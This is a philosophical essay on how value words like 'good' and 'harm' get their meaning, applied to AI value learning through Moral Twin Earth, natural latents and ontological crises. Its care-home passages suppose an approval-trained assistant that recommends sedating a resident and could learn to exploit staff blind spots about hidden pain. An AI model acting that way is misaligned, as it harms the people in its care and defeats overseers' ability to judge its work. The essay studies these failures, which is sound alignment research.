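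This is a strong reply to the original argument, since we can know that people are confident they could disagree with the Twins without knowing where that confidence comes from. But it only removes an objection to the causal theory, and gives no reason to think that moral words work like "water".

Elliott and Isserow accept that the disagreement is real but deny that it requires a shared meaning. They defend a version of descriptivism, but causal theorists could also use much of their argument. In one of their examples, two fighters know that their match will start when it next rains. One sees storm clouds to the east and says "The match will begin soon." The other replies "The wind is blowing from the west." Both statements could be true, yet the fighters disagree about when the match will start.

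Suppose an Earthling says that giving to charity is "obligatory", a Twin says it isn't, and each speaks truly in their own language. The Earthling also believes that people usually have especially weighty reasons to give, beyond their own interests. The Twin connects "obligatory" to reasons and action in a similar way, but believes that people don't usually have such reasons to give. Their beliefs about reasons conflict whatever "obligatory" means in either language. Elliott and Isserow add that the two can understand each other's moral theories, because each can learn how the other's terms relate to one another and to the world.

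A critic could ask whether "weighty reason" also refers to different things on the two planets. Elliott and Isserow reply that their argument would then apply to words for reasons too, since the two sides would still connect those words to behaviour and other non-normative facts in similar ways while applying them to different acts. This seems right for creatures as much like us as the Twins are. The reply is less convincing for a system that applies the label "obligatory" but has no further views about what anyone has reason to do, because it may have no belief about reasons that conflicts with ours.

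### Reference magnets

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson try to preserve the shared meaning. They observe that some words have more stable reference than others. "Water" refers to something else in a community with a different liquid in its rivers, but "wrong" doesn't seem to refer to something else just because a community has different moral views. They explain this with reference magnets, which are properties that are easier to refer to because they are more natural. If moral wrongness is one of these, Earthlings and Twins could both refer to it even though neither community's usage fits it exactly. At least one community would then have false moral beliefs. Neither H2O nor XYZ seems more natural than the other, so the local environment can determine which one "water" refers to.

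This fits people's judgements about both planets, but why think that wrongness is a natural property in the required sense? The usual examples of very natural properties, such as mass and charge, are basic to physics, but Boyd's cluster of goods is complicated and has vague edges. You could say that wrongness is special because it matters so much to what we should do, but you would then need to explain why importance makes a property easier to refer to.

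Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, offers a different explanation that combines assumptions about ethics with radical interpretation. Roughly, radical interpretation holds that a thinker's concepts are about whatever makes the best overall sense of what the thinker believes and does. If "wrong" guides what both communities avoid and whom they blame, the best interpretation of both may be that they are thinking about wrongness. The stability then comes from the concept's role in a thinker's life, not from how natural the property is.

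A reference magnet could likewise make the care-home system's concept refer to wellbeing despite the 20 wrong ticks, but the system would still label the wrongly ticked residents "well".

### The alien nurse

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* gives an argument that doesn't require any judgement about disagreement. In its thought experiment, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse knows that you come from one of two nearly identical planets, C-Earth or D-Earth, but not which one. She asks whether it is right to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and you answer that it is clearly wrong.

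She tells you that people on D-Earth agree with you, and that treating others as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts there. On C-Earth, total happiness regulates moral concepts, and people think you should push the man. She warns that the crash may have damaged the part of your brain that makes moral judgements. Later she returns and tells you that you come from C-Earth.

Sinhababu expects most people to say you shouldn't now conclude that pushing the man is right, or at least that the news doesn't settle the question. By contrast, if you believed that water was H2O, and then learned that a head injury had scrambled your knowledge of chemistry and that XYZ regulates "water" where you come from, you would accept that water is XYZ. Similarly, if you learned that the tall man in a photograph, not the short one, was the source of your use of "Ben", you would accept that the tall man is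 your friend Ben.

Dowell's objection to comparing languages doesn't apply here, because you are using your own word "right" throughout. Sinhababu adds that Millikan's theory agrees with people's judgements about Putnam's case, so its supporters can't easily dismiss people's judgements about the nurse. That inference is a little hasty, because a theory can agree with our judgements about water without treating them as evidence, and our judgements could be reliable about liquids but not about morality. Even so, information that settles the question for "water" seems to leave the moral question open, which is uncomfortable for causal theorists.

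In Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, you live on a planet like ours, where prejudices about race, class and gender have influenced moral judgement for thousands of years. You expected their influence to fade, but politicians are winning elections by promoting them. Suppose these prejudices turn out to be the strongest influence on moral concepts over the whole of history. On the causal theory, racism would then be right. Boyd could again reply that oppressive uses of moral language depend on its connection to real needs elsewhere, which makes this outcome less likely. But the objection only requires the case to be possible, and few people who discovered this would conclude that racism was right.

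*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) suggests a reason for the contrast with "water". We defer to scientists about what water is, but not about what is good or just. We revise our moral views when our moral theory changes, and science matters only where that theory makes it relevant. On this account, a kind can still regulate our moral beliefs, but it is one that matters normatively rather than for causal explanation. So we can't identify what "good" refers to without doing some ethics.

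### Why a theory of reference can't do our ethics for us

Hambly and Yeo, in *Against Metasemantics-First Moral Epistemology*, examine the attempt to skip the ethics. Let d be some descriptive property, such as satisfying as many desires as possible on balance. The argument runs:

1. "x is right" attributes whatever property regulates our use of "right".
2. Property d regulates our use of "right".
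3. So "x is right" is true if and only if x has d.
4. So x is right if and only if x has d.

The argument looks valid, and its conclusion is a complete theory of right action. Hambly and Yeo argue that even if we had good reason to believe Boyd's theory of reference, the argument would give us no new reason to believe its conclusion.

Part of the problem is that people won't accept that a property makes acts right until they have checked whether it matters morally, for example by considering particular acts that have it. The astronaut's refusal to give in to the nurse illustrates this commitment. It is part of the practice that a theory of moral reference is supposed to explain, but the argument bypasses it.

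The argument also tends to be circular. We usually test a theory of reference by checking whether it gives the right results in familiar cases. For moral words, this means assuming that some of our moral judgements are true, so we can't then use the theory to support those same judgements. Hambly and Yeo compare this to seeing striped animals at a zoo, concluding that they are zebras, and inferring that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. The stripes supported the conclusion only because you had already ruled out painted mules. Finally, if familiar moral judgements support the argument's conclusion, they support it directly, and the theory of reference is unnecessary.

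The same limits apply to AI, although Hambly and Yeo don't discuss it. Suppose researchers established exactly which property regulates a model's use of "good". They would have learned something valuable about the model, but they would still have to ask whether that property is worth promoting. Finding out which property regulates the word among the people who trained the model wouldn't answer this either.

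### A system that learned "good" from approval

Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about people, has a close counterpart in machines. Suppose developers train an assistant to advise care homes, and reward it whenever managers approve of its advice. The managers like quiet residents. After enough training, the assistant applies "good" to whatever the managers would approve of. It says that sedating a restless man would be good, and his daughter disagrees.

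The assistant might use "good" differently from the daughter, to refer to what managers approve of. In that case, both statements are true and don't contradict each other, and the daughter should treat the assistant's output as information about what the managers prefer.

Alternatively, the assistant could be talking about the same thing as the daughter and be wrong about it. As in the carer's case, this affects what counts as a correction, because the man's misery under sedation is evidence against the assistant's answer only if the assistant and the daughter are talking about the same thing. If the assistant also aims to answer questions about goodness correctly, it has its own reason to accept the correction. But it could share the daughter's subject without having that aim. Boyd lists among the challenges to moral realism the objection that a rational being, "or some thinking thing",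 could find moral facts irrelevant to its choices.

Boyd's theory implies different answers for different systems. If the assistant is a simple network whose only feedback is the managers' approval, training makes its statements truer of approval, so its word "good" probably refers to approval. A language model has also learned "good" from a huge amount of writing in which people respond to one another's needs. Its use of the word in care homes might then resemble sixteenth-century talk of the rights of kings, which was badly distorted in one area but kept its reference because of its connections elsewhere. The more later training changes how the model uses "good" everywhere, the weaker this comparison becomes.

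Whether the assistant is wrong about goodness or right about approval matters for how people should interpret and correct it, but the distinction doesn't protect the resident, because the assistant recommends the same sedative either way. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the corresponding point about people. If we knew perfectly what is right in the Twins' sense and acted on it, the result would be practically as bad as acting on false beliefs about what is right. A visitor who knew all the facts about both "right" and the Twins' "right" would still have to decide which to act on, and semantics wouldn't settle that choice.

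### If "good" doesn't refer to a property

All of this assumes that moral words refer to something. Non-cognitivists deny that we use these words mainly to describe things. In the simplest version of their view, calling an act wrong expresses disapproval of it or tells people not to do it. This makes it easy to explain how Earthlings and Twins disagree in Moral Twin Earth, because their attitudes conflict even if their moral words don't refer to the same property.

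For the assistant, the question becomes whether it has the relevant attitude. If it writes "sedation is wrong" but nothing in it opposes sedation, a non-cognitivist could say that it is no more making a moral judgement than an actor reading the line. The question about the word is then much closer to the question about the motivating state. This argument applies less clearly to "harm" and "wellbeing", which seem to describe people's condition as well as express an attitude to it.

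Error theorists, of whom J. L. Mackie is the best known, agree with realists that moral statements are meant to describe the world, but think that nothing has the moral properties these statements attribute to it. On this view, the assistant is wrong to call sedation good, and the daughter would be equally wrong to call the alternative good. She can still want the assistant to track whether her father is in pain and whether he has any say over his day. Those are real facts about him, and a system that learned from examples of quiet residents could miss them by tracking only whether he looks calm.

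## Are there natural boundaries for value concepts to settle on?

A nurse, a doctor and a machine could each discover whether a man is in pain. If good predictors have reason to track many of the same facts, they may form many of the same concepts, even if nobody specifies those concepts. Developers would then have less reason to worry that a model has learned one of the enormous number of unintended concepts that also fit their labels.

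The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary of something that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is useful for prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural*, which argues against the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some abstractions are natural, meaning that many kinds of learner will tend to arrive at them.

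Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* uses trees as an example. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes almost no predictable difference to anything far away, because the random motion of the air in between drowns it out. But knowing that the tree is an oak tells you a lot about oaks elsewhere. A learner with limited memory therefore does better to keep "oak" and forget the molecules. Many neural networks that learn only to predict their data do contain a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees.

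### Alice, Bob and the gas

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, express this idea mathematically. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the environment, X1 and X2, which could be two portions of the gas in a container. But the models may have different latent variables, which are hidden quantities used to explain the observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

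They require both agents' latents to satisfy a condition called mediation. A latent L mediates between X1 and X2 if

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).

Once you know L, you learn nothing more about one part by looking at the other. For example, if you roll a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help you predict the later ones only because you learn about the bias from them, so the bias mediates between the early and later rolls.

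The other condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone, so that L = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can tell the colour from any one patch.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to being one. You can estimate it accurately from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one portion from their detailed motion in another.

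The main theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates, and one of its values, m, allows the gas to be at either 20 or 30 degrees. Given m, X1 and X2 could each indicate either temperature. Mediation makes the two parts independent given m, so X1 would sometimes indicate 20 while X2 indicated 30. But redundancy means they always indicate the same temperature. Each value of Bob's latent must therefore allow only one temperature, which makes the temperature a function of his latent.

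So if Alice uses a natural latent, she can be sure that Bob's latent determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediating latent has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, because once you know X1, learning X2 tells you nothing more about X1. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2, which gives the redundancy condition.

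Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. This answers part of the worry about grue, because two learners can describe the world in very different terms and still necessarily both have the information that a natural latent carries.

### Two batches of coin flips

Few real quantities satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove versions that allow for error. They measure the error by how uncertain you remain, on average, about one variable once you know another. This uncertainty is 0 bits if you are certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses the same measure to define when one variable approximately determines another.

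In the worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and calculates the median, which for a coin is the side that came up more often, then does the same for another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, and the majority side is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority as the first.

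Knowing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which gives

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Knowing the coin's bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the two batches will almost never have different majorities.

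The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch has 800 heads, you would expect about 800 in the second, but you couldn't predict that from "mostly heads" alone. The bias is a much better candidate, since you can estimate it quite accurately from either batch.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Natural latents don't always exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if both parts of the world obey some shared constraint and are independent once you know its value. Many pairs of things are related too loosely to meet this condition.

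The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about the two observables, though they can disagree about everything else. A nurse and an AI system might agree on how a bad night's sleep affects a resident's appetite at breakfast. If the system knew more medicine and made better predictions than the nurse, the theorem would no longer apply to sleep and appetite, even if the nurse and the system were both still thinking about the resident's health.

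Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts, and critics of natural abstractions have argued that a different division can give a different result. Suppose two particles are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. You can infer which side one particle is on from the position of the other, so that information is redundant. But you could also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and knowing one of those need not help you infer the other. Wentworth replies that the local structure of physics strongly favours some divisions, since causes act on what is near them. That seems a good reply to gerrymandered variables such as "grue", but it seems weaker against centres of mass, which physicists use routinely.

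Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. Bob might be a computer that simulates every molecule in a care home. *Alignment By Default* points out that such a simulation would contain all the information about the values of the people in it, but nothing in it would single those values out. The function could also be too hard to compute. Cryptographers use scrambling functions that lose no information but nobody can reverse in practice, and under the theorem the scrambled version would be equivalent to the original.

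The theorem isn't a theory of reference. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A natural latent could be a good candidate for a concept to refer to, and perhaps a reference magnet, but a description or a causal history would still have to connect the concept to it.

The theorem also does not favour one threshold over another, which matters especially for value concepts. If temperature is redundant across a gas, so is whether it is above 26 degrees, and so is whether it is above 27.3. Bob's latent determines the answer to both questions. "Too hot for a frail resident" is a value concept that depends on such a threshold, so there may be a natural temperature scale but no natural point on it at which heat becomes harmful.

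### Could wellbeing or fairness qualify?

Whether wellbeing is a natural latent depends on which observables you pick. Suppose X1 is how a resident looks, X2 is the staff's tick, and the staff go entirely by looks. The natural latent is then apparent comfort, a surface feature. It satisfies both conditions because you can recover it from either X1 or X2, and it explains the whole connection between them.

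Now let X2 be a medical examination. Residents who hide pain look well but have poor results. Their appearance does not reveal their wellbeing, so the redundancy condition fails for exactly the people the staff overlook.

Longer records may work better. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large batches, since 500 rolls of a die reveal far more about its bias than one does. Similarly, one afternoon may reveal little about a resident, but two separate months of notes on her sleep, appetite, movement and conversation could each give nearly the same picture of her general condition. Her long-term wellbeing would then be roughly redundant between the months, though the pain of yesterday's fall would not be. Mediation is harder to satisfy because her medication and her habit of not complaining also link the two months. A latent that explained the whole connection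 would have to include them as well as her wellbeing.

The hypothesis works better for the case of the carer who took over a cheerful old man's life. His mood doesn't reveal the change, but the visitors' book is empty, somebody else manages his bank account, and he no longer chooses his meals. Each of these facts is evidence that he has lost control over his life, and a system that had to predict one of them from another would benefit from representing that loss. This is some reason to expect a good predictor to have a concept that covers the case, even if most of its "harm" examples involved distress.

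Approximate redundancy is a much weaker guarantee than it sounds. In the care home, appearance is misleading in only 20 of the 1,000 scenes. If you know only how each resident looks, your average uncertainty about whether they are well is at most about 0.14 bits. That is close to the 0.12 bits in Carol's case, so by this standard appearance approximately determines wellbeing. Yet a system relying on appearance would miss every resident who hides pain. Low average uncertainty is reassuring about coins because the failures are near-ties, where the answer matters little, but the failures with people may be the cases that matter most.

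Sometimes no observation determines the latent exactly, but each is informative about it. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell, gave the example of a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goosebumps, both depending on the temperature. If you know the temperature, you learn nothing about the skin by looking at the mirror. If you have only seen the mirror, looking at the skin adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, though you still don't know it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent like this stochastic. In *Natural Latents*, a post introducing their paper of the same name, they explain that an earlier version relied on stochastic latents, which gave much less satisfying guarantees.

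They conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with comparable error. Their 2025 proof contained an invalid step, and they published a new proof in August 2026. In the bathroom, the deterministic latent would be roughly whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror, provided goosebumps start at about the same temperature. So the concept that different learners are sure to share may be much coarser than the one we wanted. For a care home, it might be "seriously ill or not", which would be useful but would leave out most of what people mean by wellbeing.

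Fairness raises a different problem because one hiring decision rarely shows whether an employer is fair, though 2,000 might. If you split those 2,000 into two batches, each could show that the employer hires men twice as often as equally qualified women. This difference is nearly redundant between the batches, and any good model of the employer's decisions will contain it.

But suppose the rates are equal for equally qualified applicants, and that poorer applicants have had less chance to become qualified. One person says the process is fair because it treats equal qualifications equally, while another says it is unfair because it ignores unequal schooling. They can agree on every prediction about the employer and share every latent in their models, and each can predict exactly which cases the other would call unfair. Natural latents would help them understand each other, but wouldn't determine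 who is right about fairness.

### Do networks arrive at the same representations?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the idea behind the hypothesis as the view that images, texts and brain activity are all projections of one reality. If so, models that learn from any of them should approach the same description of that reality.

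To test this, you can give a vision model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, you list the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, do the same for its caption in the language model, and count how many items appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues reported that the models' representations became more similar as the models got larger, both on measures like this one and on measures that compare overall geometry.

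Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size itself inflates many of these scores. A wider network represents each input with more numbers, which produces more accidental similarity when the sample is limited. For common measures of overall geometry, the score that two unrelated networks get by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the best score will tend to be higher for the deeper models even if there is no real similarity.

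Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which inputs were paired with which, so that any remaining similarity was accidental, and comparing the real score with the shuffled ones. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The overlap in neighbours survived, partly because chance affects that measure much less. With 1,000 inputs and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 1% (10/999) of their neighbours on average. The models matched on "who is near whom", but not on how far away the neighbours were.

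This is still substantial evidence of convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some kind of convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations converge to. Results on smaller networks are more mixed. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda found that networks trained on the same algebraic task differed in which representations they learned and in what order, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

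Agreement about a value concept's neighbours would be helpful but incomplete. Two models might both place the carer's case near cases of financial abuse and far from cases of ordinary nursing, and still draw the boundary of "harm" on different sides of it. They might also agree because both learned the same surface feature. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that unless something fixes what a representation is about, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for a shared grasp of reality. If two models represent wellbeing and cheerfulness in the same way, their agreement doesn't tell us whether the representation is about wellbeing, cheerfulness, or either one indiscriminately. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in particular tasks, which would at least help to separate these possibilities.

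### Are human values a natural category?

*Alignment By Default* makes the optimistic case that human values are a natural category, even though evolution assembled them from heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth argues that evolution assembled trees just as haphazardly, and "tree" is still a natural category. "Human" is natural in the same way, and Wentworth expects people's values to be one of the main components of that concept, as branching patterns are for trees. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a simple representation of human values.

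Wentworth has since narrowed the claim. He endorses the view that the things people value, such as friends, music and trees, are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are, and thinks kindness and cooperation are more likely to be. The narrower claim is more plausible, but it leaves much of the problem unsolved, because two systems could have the same concepts of pain and freedom and still disagree about how much pain is worth enduring to stay free.

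Much of the disagreement may come from an ambiguity in "human values are natural". It could mean that every learner would form the concept, even aliens who had never met us. This seems unlikely, because such aliens would probably have the concept of a sphere but not of the exact shape of a human body. A much more plausible reading is that any learner that has to deal with people will form a concept of what people value, just as aliens who lived among us would soon need a concept of the human shape. People's ideas of fairness affect wages, elections and divorces, so a system that predicts any of these would likely do better by representing those ideas.

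However, this second argument supports only a concept of what people consider fair. A system could form that concept even if people were mistaken about fairness, just as a historian can understand the divine right of kings without believing in it. By the same reasoning, "what staff would tick" may also be a natural concept, at least for anything that has to predict the staff's behavior.

An informal test for a natural abstraction is whether people can grasp it from a few examples without a definition. "Harm" seems to pass, while "evolutionary fitness" is harder to grasp this way. But people who learn "harm" already have similar bodies, needs and upbringings to their teachers, so the test may show what is natural for humans rather than for learners in general.

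Critics who have examined the mathematics accept that it would matter a great deal for alignment if people and AI systems learned the same abstractions, but they object that the theorems don't show that this happens. Theorems about latents establish what follows if a concept is redundant, but only experiments can show whether "harm" is redundant. Others question even the textbook example of temperature. Physicists have to choose how coarsely to describe particles to derive thermodynamics from their motion, so temperature may depend partly on that choice. This objection is weakened by the fact that observers with very different purposes still make compatible choices about temperature, though there is no comparable agreement about fairness.

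Practical nihilists raise a more basic objection. They hold that there are no right or wrong answers about what to do or what to value. A nihilist could accept that pain is as natural a category as temperature but deny that this gives anyone a reason to prevent it. The problem doesn't depend on nihilism. On Moral Twin Earth, total happiness might be a natural latent in one community's affairs and respect for persons in the other's, and discovering this would not settle their argument. Naturalness could explain why many learners form a concept without explaining why the thing it refers to matters.

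*Alignment By Default* describes how a concept could become a motivating state. Developers would take a model that already has a simple representation of human values and train it further on imperfect data about what people want. The hope is that the model will use this representation to predict the data, and that the representation will come to steer what the model does. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values, but noisy enough that the model can't learn how people produced the data and predict that instead. Wentworth admits that such a middle ground may not exist. The care-home example suggests why, since a capable model is likely to find the pattern in the staff's mistakes.

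Wentworth estimates a 10 to 20% chance of success given a simple representation of human values, and gives the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth most expects it to fail because developers keep whichever systems appear to work, and so select for systems that look right. An accurate concept of wellbeing wouldn't prevent this, because a system that aimed at approval could use the same concept to work out which residents' pain the staff would never notice.

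## What happens to a value concept when the system's ontology changes?

A system could form an accurate concept of wellbeing and later learn enough to replace the world model that contained it. The theorem about natural latents doesn't cover this case, because it compares learners that divide the world into the same parts. An ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables a system uses to model the world. If a system's goal refers to objects in its old ontology, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis.

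People go through something similar. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and then stops believing in God. She may well keep helping the poor, but she has to find a new basis for it because her view of the world no longer includes the God who commanded it.

### The diamond maximizer

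The standard example for machines is an imaginary agent whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky founded to explain ideas in AI safety. Diamond is a convenient goal because it seems easy to define precisely, with the amount of diamond being the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

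Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, as a physicist in 1900 might have. They give the agent unlimited computing power and a set of hypotheses, each describing a complete universe made of atoms. In these hypotheses, a carbon atom is a basic object with the code number 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, the agent counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. It then picks the action with the highest expected count.

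Real atoms have parts and obey quantum mechanics, so all of the agent's hypotheses are false. A person who wanted diamonds and learned about nuclear physics would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus some electrons. The agent can't do this, because it has no hypothesis in which atoms have parts. The simplest hypothesis that fits its observations is that it lives in a universe of basic atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this imagined computer. It is hard to say what it would do, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its programmers wanted.

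You could describe this agent as unable to believe in a universe made of quarks, or as not caring what happens in one. Arbital points out that both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Observers who saw the agent ignore a real diamond could not tell whether its beliefs or its values had gone wrong.

Giving the agent today's physics would fix this failure, but physicists have had quantum field theory for less than a century and may find a more fundamental theory. A realistic system would also have the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would use concepts such as wings to design an aeroplane and atoms to do chemistry, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds at any time. The care-home system could begin with a single number for each resident's mood and later replace it with 300 variables, none of which is mood.

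A reader of Arbital objected that the problem is an artefact of the diamond maximizer example, because nobody would write a real system's goal by hand in terms of atoms. The reader argued that a system that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same method to work out what programmers are under a new physics. This is a good objection to treating the diamond maximizer as a forecast. Current language models support it, since they learn "diamond" from text and can discuss diamonds as gems, lattices of atoms or quantum systems without losing track of the subject. But the objection only shows that a system can update its concept of a diamond, and the same reader agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the real world seems to be a genuine problem.

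### A corridor that grows

De Blanc looked for a procedure that would automatically translate a goal from one ontology to another. Defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs would avoid the crisis, since the inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc rejected this because we usually want an agent to change the world, and an agent that pursues certain inputs may tamper with them instead.

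The procedure starts with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model according to how desirable it is. When the agent adopts a new model, it needs a map φ that translates each new state into old ones. The map is stochastic, meaning that it can spread one new state over several old states with different probabilities. The value of a new state s is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

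U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t, s) × U(t).

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new ones. It need not be an exact inverse of φ. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, one can translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what happens if the agent moves right, and translate the result back. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and each model should also predict what the agent will see.

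Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ be the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ be the probabilities of each observation in each state. The maps should make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they match.

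De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for good maps from random starting points, and the best φ from ten runs was:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
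|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cell 4, the old right end, was worth 1, and the other old cells were worth 0. Only new cell 5 translates into old cell 4, so new cell 5 gets a value of 1 and the other new cells get 0. The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

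If the goal had been to stand in the old second cell, the result would be less clear, with new cell 2 worth 1 and new cell 3 worth 0.503. The old second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, the first description fits cell 2 and the second fits cell 3. Nothing in the old goal determined which description mattered.

The map gives more weight to being next to the left end, which seems reasonable, but the 0.503 is odd. It makes the agent treat new cell 3 as a gamble with roughly even odds of being the right place. The agent would choose cell 3 for certain over a 50% chance of cell 2 and a 50% chance of nothing. Yet it already knows the corridor perfectly, and the only open question is what its goal should now mean.

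De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. This holds for the end cells, but a round trip from cell 3 of the new ontology returns to cell 3 with a probability of only 0.276. It leads to cell 2 with probability 0.360 and to cell 4 with probability 0.355. The old ontology has no cell two steps from both ends, so it cannot represent cell 3's position.

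This matters more for values than for corridors. Suppose the care-home system values residents being calm, and its improved model distinguishes contented residents from sedated ones. If both new states map to the old state "calm", the system gives both the full value of "calm". A map from new states to old ones can't give weight to a difference the old ontology left out, even when people would say that difference is what matters.

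De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and intended to start discussion. It works only for models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and takes too much computation for large models. It also has much in common with descriptivism. A new state inherits value from an old one by playing a similar role, regardless of how the states are labeled, much as the Ramsey–Lewis method applies the name "harm" to a property because of the role it plays. The fixed sensors and motors serve the same purpose as the words that speakers already understand in that method, since they stop the map from swapping the left end with the right.

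*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) suggests a similar approach for an agent that has to learn its model from scratch. The programmers write the goal as a specification, and the agent looks for structures in its learned model that match it. Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection to Hibbard's earlier plan still applies if an unintended structure also matches the specification.

### Phlogiston and dephlogisticated air

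Scientists have changed their ontologies many times, so philosophers can test theories of reference on real cases. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Nothing fits that description, so descriptivists can easily explain why "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything.

Descriptivism can imply too often that terms fail to refer. If every term gets its reference from its place in a whole theory, and the theory is false, then none of its terms refer. Devitt notes that this would probably apply to today's science, because scientists will replace today's theories too. If a system kept improving its model, descriptivism would repeatedly imply that its earlier value concepts had referred to nothing.

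A purely causal theory has the opposite problem. It implies that if chemists introduced "phlogiston" to name whatever causes combustion, the word referred to oxygen all along, and "phlogiston exists" was true. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* describes several attempts to find a middle way, including Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt. Under this principle, a mistaken description still refers if the speaker would accept a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr held false beliefs about electrons and later revised them, so "electron" referred even in his early work. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction would turn a description of phlogiston into one of oxygen. Hao replies that we have no criterion for which corrections are reasonable.

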